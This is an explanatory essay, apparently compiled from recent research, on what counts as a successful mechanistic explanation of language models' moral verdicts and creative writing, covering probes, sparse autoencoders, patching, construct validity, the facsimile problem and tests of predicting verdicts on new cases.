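# Success criteria for mechanistic explanations of moral judgement and creative writing in language models

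## Moral verdicts, creative text and how researchers look inside a model

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. Much of this work concerns language models, which are networks that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Some researchers now apply these methods to moral judgement and creative writing, two kinds of behaviour that have no agreed right answer.

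*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* by Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) uses the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" as its opening example. A model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong". One researcher might explain this by listing the parts of the network that raise the probability of "justified". Another might produce a vector of numbers that reverses the answer when added inside the network. A philosopher might prefer to say that the model gives a life more weight than property. It is not obvious which of these counts as an explanation, or whether they compete. Nor can anyone settle the matter by looking up the correct verdict. The possible answers to the Heinz dilemma, an older and longer version of the case that appears in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023), include "can't decide". In that dilemma, a druggist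 charges $2,000 for a drug that might save a dying woman, and her husband, who can raise only half, breaks in to steal it.

A different task is to complete a rhyming couplet. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The rhyme is easy to check, but the quality of the line is harder to judge, and many other lines would also have been suitable.

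### Parts of the model and tools for studying them

A model processes text in layers. At each token, after each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, write one layer's work as a sum, which in words is:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

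The feed-forward block works on each token separately, while attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Attention heads are therefore the only way "dying" can affect the prediction made at "morally", or "fright" can affect the end of the next line. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state of the last token.

A hidden state contains all that the model has worked out at that position so far, but nothing labels what its numbers represent. Attention heads are easier to isolate because their outputs are added together, so a researcher can study one at a time. A head's function is harder to identify because heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

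Many experiments start from minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one respect, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Any difference in the model's response must come from the changed word, but researchers cannot tell from the pair which property of that word matters. Comparing sets of prompts carries a similar risk. If only the moral prompts contain the word "morally", a part of the model that responds to the word will look like one that responds to morality. Liga and colleagues designed their study to remove this confusion.

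A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six categories of moral concern at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. For every category, the probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but the test sets were so small that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

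Probes find only the properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set. The set typically holds 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty keeps most weights at zero. An SAE can find features that no researcher had in mind, but its features leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct, and a feature's name remains a guess until researchers test it.

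Activation patching tests causes directly. A researcher runs the "mocking" prompt but replaces the output of one head with the output that the same head gave on the "comforting" prompt. The effect of the head is the change in the answer:

effect = score with the copied output − score without it

Here the score could be the probability of approving words minus that of disapproving ones. A large effect shows that the head influences this answer on this pair, but not which aspect of the prompt it responds to. Mixing two runs can also produce artefacts. Ablation removes a part's output, or replaces it with its average, to test whether the model depends on that part. It cannot show that the part has only one function, because removing a part with several functions disrupts all of them.

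Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. To make the vector, researchers often average the hidden states over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. They multiply the vector by a number to set the steering strength. In *What's the plan?* (2026), a vector for "-ore" rhymes led a model to end a couplet on "core" even though the first line ended in "brick". Steering shows that adding a vector can change the behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction without steering. The same vector may also change other behaviour.

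Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from probing as weak and that from patching and ablation as strong. Patching and ablation take more compute, because each part tested usually needs its own run.

### Names for what the tools find

Researchers need terms to describe what an attention head or a feature contributes to a moral verdict, and they usually take these terms from philosophy or psychology.

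Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. On the medicine prompt, a utilitarian weighs the child's life against the owner's loss and any further consequences, such as another patient going without, and will often approve of the theft. Kantian deontology, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, ties rightness to duty. It holds that people may act only on principles they could will everybody to follow, and may never treat a person merely as a means. A Kantian has reason to reject the principle "steal whenever the need is great enough", because ownership could hardly survive if everybody acted on it.

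Language models produce arguments of both kinds. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-397B was asked about pushing a stranger to save five workers and generated the objection that this would treat the stranger "merely as a means". *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the contrast without naming either theory. Its utilitarian prompts end in "Which is preferable?" and its deontological ones in "Should this scenario occur?" Prompts that named a theory would have tested whether the model can follow an instruction to apply it.

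Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory of the concerns from which people's moral judgements arise, not of which judgements are right. The version that Reblitz-Richardson uses has six foundations in two groups. The individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) protect individuals, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) hold groups together. In the medicine prompt, care for the child conflicts with fairness to the owner and, if theft is illegal, with authority.

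The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and her definition is a common starting point. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The couplet's "fright" and "night" rhyme perfectly, but English verse has paired them so often that the rhyme is neither new nor surprising. An explanation of how a model finds a rhyme therefore explains a skill that poets use, but may leave out everything that makes a poem creative.

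### What makes an explanation mechanistic

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term "mechanistic explanation" for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network and its probabilities. A chatbot is a larger system that adds at least a rule for picking one token from those probabilities. The second line of a couplet depends on a series of such picks, so a model-level explanation covers the probabilities at each step but not the chance involved in each pick. Qwen's remark about the stranger fails this condition because it is part of the system's output, and models do not reliably describe the process behind their answers.

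An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. As a counterexample, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because "the aether" pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has causes and effects, but the aether does not exist. "The model feels sorry for the child" has the same fault unless something in the network fits that description.

To be causal-mechanistic, the explanation must also trace every step from cause to effect. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law, while "the atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases their average spacing" gives a mechanism. A probe alone cannot supply this kind of explanation because it shows only a correlation. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields predictions a test could refute (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *Evaluating Explanations*). For example, if a certain head carries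 approval of the theft, then replacing its output with one from a disapproving run should make "justified" less likely.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, or agreement between explanation and model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Neither kind depends on whether the model's verdict is morally right.

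These conditions are not enough to separate successful explanations from failed ones. Every network has a complete record of its arithmetic from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that this record is a formal proof that the input gives that output, but they think it is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They also describe a case in which two research teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations looked valid.

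### Four standards of success

Researchers have proposed several further conditions, four of which recur. Sharkey and colleagues include two of these when they define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as more precise control.

By the standard of prediction, an explanation succeeds if we can use it to predict what the model will do in cases that were not used to find it. Moral verdicts can depend on details that are easy to overlook. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without extended reasoning, accepted theft out of necessity by a desperately poor parent and by a working-class one, but not by a middle-class professional. An explanation that mentioned only need and property would have to account for that difference.

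An explanation meets the standard of precise causal control if acting on the parts it names changes the intended behaviour and leaves closely related behaviour alone. The standard of short description favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state, including the bits needed to list the cases it gets wrong. If those cases weren't counted, a short false explanation would score better than a longer true one. The standard of intelligibility requires that people can follow the explanation and reason with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that this may not always be possible, since a model could depend on "alien concepts" that no human can grasp.

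For the two examples, the standards come to this:

| Standard | The verdict on stealing medicine | The line that should rhyme with "fright" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new cases | Say in advance whether "justified" stays ahead of "wrong" if the child has only a cold, or the thief means to sell the medicine | Say in advance which word will end the line after a first line nobody has tried, and perhaps what the rest of the line will contain |
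| Precise causal control | Reverse this verdict without changing the verdicts on lying or on theft for profit | Move the ending from "night" to a chosen word without spoiling the grammar, the metre or the sense |
| Short description | State the mechanism and its exceptions in fewer bits than a plain list of the model's verdicts would take | State how the model arrives at its lines in fewer bits than the lines themselves would take |
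| Intelligibility to people | Use terms that a person can reason with, such as harm or ownership, or teach the person new ones | Use terms that a reader or a poet can reason with, such as rhyme, image or tone, or teach new ones |

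## What is missing when there is no ground truth

When a language model adds 17 and 25, anyone can check whether its answer is 42. Machine learning researchers call such a reference answer the ground truth. The complaint that morality and creativity have no ground truth can mean that there is no agreed right verdict, no agreed definition of the behaviour, or no independent record of how the model works. These gaps cause different problems for someone trying to explain the model.

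Most tests of moral judgement assume that a right verdict exists. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as expert or crowd answers. Snoswell et al. object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Only ten of the papers tested whether a verdict was reasonable independently of any reference answer. Creative writing also lacks a single correct answer, since many different second lines could complete a couplet.

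A separate problem is that moral judgement and creativity lack agreed definitions. Both are constructs, meaning properties that researchers infer from several imperfect measures and never observe directly. Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong" only because "morally wrong" is a common phrase. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether it has made a moral judgement.

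Researchers can read every number in an open model, but they have no document that states which higher-level account of the mechanism is correct. This is also true for tasks with right answers, such as arithmetic. Knowing that 42 is the correct sum isn't enough to work out how the model got it, because there are many ways to add.

### A sceptical argument

A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. An explanation succeeds only if it matches a truth.
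2. For moral judgement and creative writing, no such truth is available.
3. Therefore, nobody can show that an explanation of either has succeeded.

The conclusion follows only if "truth" means the same thing in both premises. If it means the right moral verdict, the first premise is false, because an explanation can be faithful to the model whether or not the model's verdict is right, just as engineers can explain why a faulty calculator gives a wrong answer. The exception is explaining why one model gives *better* moral advice than another, or why its poems are *good*, which does require a standard for what counts as better or good.

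If "truth" means the mechanism, the first premise is plausible, but the second confuses the lack of a written description of the mechanism with the lack of a mechanism. Physiologists had no such description when they worked out how blood circulates, but they made progress by tying off vessels and observing where the blood collected. Researchers can intervene on a network in a similar way, using patching and ablation. These interventions can refute an explanation but cannot prove one, and several explanations of the same model may survive them. The sceptic is therefore right that no explanation is certain, but this is true of most empirical science.

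The argument is strongest when "truth" means an agreed description of the behaviour. One team might define moral judgement as the difference between the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong" after a fixed prompt. Another might define it as what the model does when it has to make a decision in a simulated job. The teams could find different parts of the network, each faithfully explain the behaviour they measured, and have no way to settle which of them had explained moral judgement. Either team could make a narrower claim, for example that it has explained the difference between the probabilities of two words on 200 prompts. That claim is testable, but few people are interested in it. To claim that it has explained moral judgement, a team needs evidence that its measure tracks that construct.

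### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they had tests for traits such as anxiety but nothing definitive to check them against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an examination and fall after a sedative. Each successful prediction supports both the test and the theory, but a failed one doesn't show which of them is wrong.

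*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added a procedure in which a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different measures of the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different traits, even when the method is the same. Without discriminant evidence, the researcher can't rule out that two questionnaires agree only because both are questionnaires.

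The same reasoning applies to labels that researchers attach to parts of a model:

| Kind of evidence | An attention head labelled "moral" | A steering vector labelled "creativity" |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | The head affects the verdict whether the model completes a sentence, answers yes or no, or chooses between two acts | The vector raises the ratings of expert readers as well as an automatic score for novelty |
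| Discriminant | The head has much less effect on judgements of manners or legality in the same format | The vector does more than make the text longer or the vocabulary rarer |
| Network of expected relations | The head's effect grows with the harm done and ignores the day of the week | The vector changes poems a good deal and sums hardly at all |

A high probe accuracy or a large patching effect fills at most one cell of this table. Even in the convergent row, the formats are not really independent if every prompt contains the same cue word.

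A measure that is valid for people may not be valid for models. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid ones. People's scores correlate with their scores on older creativity tests and stay stable on retesting. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) gave the task to a range of language models and also scored 500 lists of nouns drawn at random from a lexical database. No family of models beat the random lists at any sampling setting. A high score therefore cannot show that a model is creative, and a vector that raised the score might only have made the output more random. The paper's revised test also requires the words to relate to a cue such as "unity", so random lists no longer score well.

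Moral values raise a similar doubt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' answers to value questionnaires lack the structure that the underlying theory predicts, and that the values a model reports do not predict its later judgements. The paper also tests whether models have a ranking of values at all, by asking five models which of two violations is worse, for example an act of disloyalty or one that causes physical harm. Each model made one set of choices for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, giving 12 sets per model and 60 in all. A ranking must be transitive: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

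The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets when at least half of the probability on each pair had to agree with the ranking, but in only 8 sets when the threshold was nine-tenths. Showing the same two options in reverse order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A researcher who looked for the attention heads that implement that averaged ranking would be trying to explain something the model does not do in any single set. Extended reasoning, which the models did not use, might have made their choices more orderly.

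### How far measures of creativity agree

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic measures of creativity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The Creativity Index measures how little of the wording also occurs in large collections of web text. The third measure counts repeated grammatical patterns, and the fourth is a language model's grade of the text against a rubric. The creative writing test used 150 film plots written by people, labelled creative, and 150 written by models, labelled uncreative. These labels are crude, though readers in a separate comparison found the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs.

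The measures disagreed about which plots were more creative. The Creativity Index averaged 0.72 for the human plots and 0.53 for the models' plots, but perplexity was slightly higher for the models' plots, which would make them more creative. On a second task, solving practical problems with everyday objects, the Creativity Index was 0.76 for unconventional solutions and 0.75 for conventional ones. It also gave different averages for summaries of the same films from different websites, so it depends on wording even when the story stays the same.

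The best model judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. When a plot counted as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, the judge distinguished human plots from models' plots with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A similar rule gave 54% for introductions to research papers. The figure for plots is low largely because the threshold was strict, and only 3 of the 300 plots passed, all of them human. The judge could still tell the two groups apart to some extent, since its scores averaged 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for the models' plots, a gap of about one standard deviation.

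The judge's inconsistency is a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues had it assess 20 problem-solving cases three times each, and its three judgements agreed in only 40% of them. More than half of those consistent judgements were wrong. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory judgements in about a fifth of cases. Twenty cases is a small sample, but a measure this inconsistent cannot agree closely with any other. Someone who tests a steering vector with such a judge could easily mistake noise for a gain in creativity.

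A model judge agrees more closely with a particular reader when it is trained to predict that reader's judgements. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict how each of three experts would answer questions about the originality and flexibility of 48 stories. The correlation with the experts' answers was between 0.52 and 0.61, depending on the size of the judge. GPT-5, which saw one example of the expert's judgements, reached 0.24. The comparison may overstate the trained judges' advantage, because one of their inputs is calculated partly from the expert's written explanation of the verdict. Training a judge on one expert also changes the target from "creative" to "original according to this expert", which is clearer and means that disagreement between experts no longer counts as error.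 However, a result for one expert may not hold for another.

It also helps to break creativity into parts. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define three quantities over the responses that a model might give to a prompt:

- quality = the expected usefulness of a response
- diversity = the expected difference between two independent responses to the same prompt
- novelty = the expected difference between a response and the most similar of a set of ordinary responses

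Chen and colleagues sampled each response under one of several standing instructions chosen to produce different behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 5, average diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 and novelty from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. If a steering vector had the same effects, whether to call it a "creativity" vector would depend on how much quality one was willing to give up. A researcher can avoid this dispute by stating which quantity the vector changes. Diversity is also defined over a set of responses, so an explanation of how a model wrote one poem cannot account for it.

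### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Good performance does not establish competence because of the facsimile problem. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise it in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

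There is some evidence that a model's moral language can fail to match its moral choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly gave justifications typical of the most mature stages of a well-known scale of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. Some models' justifications did not fit the actions they chose.

A mechanistic explanation can succeed despite the facsimile problem. If a model's moral answers are a facsimile, a faithful explanation would reveal that. But researchers must first specify how a facsimile would differ from competent moral judgement inside the network. A facsimile might only link "stealing" to "wrong", whereas a competent process would combine the child's need with the owner's loss, so that changing either could change the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues doubt that present methods can confirm that a verdict rests on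 morally relevant considerations, although these methods can trace some causal links in smaller models.

Haas and colleagues recommend tests to catch a facsimile. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, discussed them with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. The tests would use questions that were not in the model's training data, repeat them in different wordings and formats, and vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the deceit happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

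Other researchers have tried to do without a human answer key altogether. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set four conditions that any coherent way of deciding should meet. Verdicts should stay the same under paraphrase. As the stakes rise, they may change in one direction but should not swing back and forth. They should not be close to a coin toss. And a model should not choose an option when another is permitted and everyone concerned prefers it. For the condition on rising stakes, the score is roughly

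monotonicity = change from the lowest to the highest level ÷ sum of the changes between neighbouring levels, ignoring their direction

with a correction for sampling noise. A rate that climbs steadily scores 1, and one that climbs and then returns to its starting point scores 0. Only the last condition makes a moral assumption, and it is a mild one.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant and must decide whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one job for eight of the nine models. According to Libert and colleagues, this could mean either that the model has a stable policy that the wording obscures,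 or that it has no policy beyond its dependence on the wording. If the second is true, a researcher cannot explain "the model's verdict on stealing medicine", because there is a separate verdict for each way of asking.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated emotional story or an old chat. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a model's lists was 0.80 to 0.86 for the same case and 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. This is a weak test, and as Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that produced the same generic list every time would also pass. The two results are compatible, because a model may name the same considerations each time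 and still weigh them differently when it has to act. In that case, explaining how a model recognises harm would only partly explain its verdicts.

Henselmans and colleagues score how well a model defends its verdict. They identify the type of argument it used, such as an argument from consequences, and ask it the critical questions for that type. Two language models then grade the answers. These judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, which is far more consistent than the creativity judge. But agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, not validity, and Kilov and colleagues object that a model can judge moral sensitivity only if it already has it. A good facsimile would also be expected to argue fluently. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model, the type of argument in the reasoning before the verdict differed from the type in the justification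 afterwards. This may be the most useful finding for mechanistic work, because researchers who label a component by the justification it seems to match may have picked the wrong text.

### Test beds with a simple or known mechanism

The only gap researchers can close is the missing record of the mechanism, which they can do by building a model whose mechanism they already know. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, *Tracr*, that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. Since the program is known, anyone can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. However, the programs do things like sorting and counting, and a moral rule written for this purpose would be just as artificial.

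Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, instead trained a very small transformer on human choices from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. For each of 23 types of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, the network receives the type, the number present and the side they are on. It receives no text. It has two layers and 104,000 parameters, roughly ten thousand times fewer than OLMo-2 1B, and it predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios held out from training.

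To look for the mechanism, Goel and colleagues first estimated how much weight the network gave to each type of character. They then labelled every scenario according to which side had the larger total weight. Because these labels describe the network's own scoring, not who deserves to be spared, the search didn't require moral ground truth. It identified 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block. A simple classifier could predict the label from their contribution with about 95% accuracy. But when Goel and colleagues removed these neurons, the network's agreement with the labels fell by only 1.2 percentage points, from about 92%. Always guessing the more common label would give 77.7% agreement, so the neurons accounted for about 8% of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the chosen ones do matter, but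 most of the mechanism must be elsewhere or have a backup.

Some of this carries over to large models. If neurons in a network this small can encode a verdict almost perfectly yet contribute little to it, researchers should expect the same in a large model, which has more room for duplication. A method that misses most of the mechanism in the small network shouldn't be trusted on a harder case, and one that finds it may still fail on a harder case.

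The location of each preference within the network is less likely to carry over to a language model. Goel and colleagues found that the preference for sparing law-abiding people over criminals arose mainly in the first layer and the preference for humans over animals in the second. But they designed the input assuming that moral choice depends only on who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on. The medicine prompt involves ownership and need, which the small network cannot represent, and a language model must first work out from the words who is doing what to whom. A closer test would be to train a language model on stories whose verdicts all follow from one known rule. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model had learned that rule or a shortcut that gives the same answers.

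## Predicting moral verdicts on new cases

A moral rule and a shortcut can give the same verdict on every case in a dataset but different verdicts on a case outside it. This is the main reason to judge explanations by their predictions. An explanation meets this standard if researchers can use it to predict from the model's hidden states, before the model answers, its verdicts on cases unlike those used to build the explanation.

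For example, a researcher might propose that a model approves of a theft when its hidden states represent the thief's need more strongly than the owner's loss. She would estimate both quantities with probes, use some of her cases to choose a threshold, and then keep the probes and threshold fixed. For each new case, she would record her prediction before the model answers. Most studies test something simpler, a single probe trained directly on verdicts. Such a probe indicates how well the hidden states predict the verdict before the model answers, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches that verdict.

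A probe that predicts a verdict before the answer may only be reading the word the model is about to write. This happens when a model answers in one word and the probe uses the final hidden state of the last prompt token. Written reasoning causes a related problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. In two model families, probes at such points recovered the upcoming name far better than the eventual answer, although the eventual answer dominated in another setting. If a model is about to write "some would call this wrong, but", a probe placed just before "wrong" could detect that word rather than the verdict.

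Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, avoid this by reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They asked five small open models whether everyday actions from the Social Chemistry dataset were acceptable, and let each model reason in writing before it answered. Their probe was the average hidden state of the training cases that ended in "yes" minus the average of those that ended in "no". On 500 other cases from the same dataset, the probe gave a "yes" case a higher score than a "no" case 99.3% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. For logic puzzles, where the reasoning helped most, the figure was only 69% to 88%. The models' verdicts on the everyday cases could therefore largely be predicted before the reasoning began. These results do not establish whether the same probes would work on a different sort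 of moral case.

### The model's verdict, human labels and topics

Many probing studies predict something other than the model's verdict. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to distinguish prompts that human annotators had labelled permissible from those they had labelled prohibited. The probe classified all 240 test prompts correctly, but the model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the human labels on only 61% of them. The probe would therefore have predicted the model's own answer on only 61% of the prompts, even though it had found information that would have helped the model agree with people.

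Other probes decode what a text is about. Liga and colleagues showed 14 models short phrases followed by "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for five standards, such as morality and etiquette. In 81% to 92% of cases, the models gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen. But comforting a crying child and mocking one are both moral matters, and they deserve opposite verdicts. Identifying the standard perfectly would therefore not help a probe predict which of the two the model would approve of.

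### How different the new cases are

A new case can differ from the old ones in its wording, a morally relevant detail, or the kind of dilemma it presents, and each of these differences tests a different thing.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave the stories to four models. Small edits, such as changing the weather or dropping a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves when van Nuenen and Sachdeva simply repeated the question, which was 4% to 13%. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to another part of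 the prompt, could matter even more: verdicts under these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time.

These figures show that a test on reworded cases can be easy to pass. A predictor that repeated the verdict on the original story, without reading any hidden states, would be right 92.5% of the time after small edits and about 76% of the time after a change in point of view. An explanation should beat that predictor, and it should do so on the cases where the verdict changed.

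For changes in morally relevant details, the most direct evidence comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and made up to three variants of each. One variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, for example by turning the hostages into "your family". Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with different question formats and both orders of the options. The measure was

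shift = probability of breaking the rule in the variant − probability in the original

Nearly all models became more willing to break the rule, with most average shifts between 5 and 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people, it had the smallest effect, at about 8 points, while closeness had the largest, at about 12. A researcher who assumed that models respond to context as people do would therefore rank the effects incorrectly.

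Shifts of this size make plain accuracy a poor measure. If the probability of breaking the rule rises from 20% to 30%, keeping the rule is still the more likely answer, and a predictor that ignored the new detail would still be correct. A better test is to predict the shift for each dilemma and compare it with the actual shift. Sauter and Schirmer did not check whether equally small but morally irrelevant changes would have similar effects, so some of the shift may come from the extra words. It is also debatable whether vivid screams are a new moral consideration or only a more forceful description of an old one.

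Predicting verdicts on a new kind of dilemma is the hardest test, and there is less evidence about it. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict the answer that Llama 3.1 8B would reach after written reasoning. They tested some of these probes on datasets not used in training. Letting a probe answer whenever it was confident enough cut computation by 81% on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3%. However, the datasets mostly contained factual questions and judgements of sentiment, and the probes could abstain on difficult cases. The probes also did worse when the model wrote longer answers, as it often does for moral dilemmas.

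Reblitz-Richardson found that the direction for a conflict between two moral foundations is only partly a combination of the directions for each foundation. A predictor built from cases of pure harm and pure disloyalty may therefore miss what the model does in a dilemma where avoiding harm requires disloyalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers "wrong" on 800 of 1,000 dilemmas and "not wrong" on the other 200. A probe that reads the hidden states before the answer also predicts "wrong" 800 times, and its predictions match the model's answers on 860 dilemmas. The counts must then be as follows:

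| | Probe predicts "wrong" | Probe predicts "not wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "wrong" | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Model answers "not wrong" | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

An agreement of 86% sounds good, but a rule that always predicted "wrong" would already reach 80%. Two unrelated predictors that each chose "wrong" 80% of the time would both choose it on 64% of the dilemmas and both reject it on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a predictor achieves:

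kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

The probe achieved a little over half of the possible improvement. On the more informative dilemmas, the 200 where the model did not answer "wrong", the probe was right 65% of the time.

Now suppose that a classifier given only the text of the dilemmas matches the model's verdict on 85% of them. The probe, which uses the hidden states, then does better by one percentage point, or ten dilemmas, and even this difference may be luck. If exactly one of the two predictors is right on 100 dilemmas, the probe is right on 55 of those and the text classifier on 45, a split that a fair coin would often produce.

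Whether a model's internal states predict its behaviour better than a text classifier does depends heavily on how good the classifier is. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared how well probes and a word-frequency classifier predicted whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model had reasoned, the probes were only modestly better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether its answers to logic questions would be correct. These predictions were clearly better than those of a word-frequency classifier, but not better than those of a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

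A model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could reproduce them. A probe can beat a text classifier only because the model has already computed something that the classifier has not. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which concerns the prediction of story events, sensibly gives the text predictors exactly the same text as the model had at that point and requires the probe to beat two strong predictors. Even then, the paper claims an advantage only over those two predictors and doesn't conclude that the text lacks the information.

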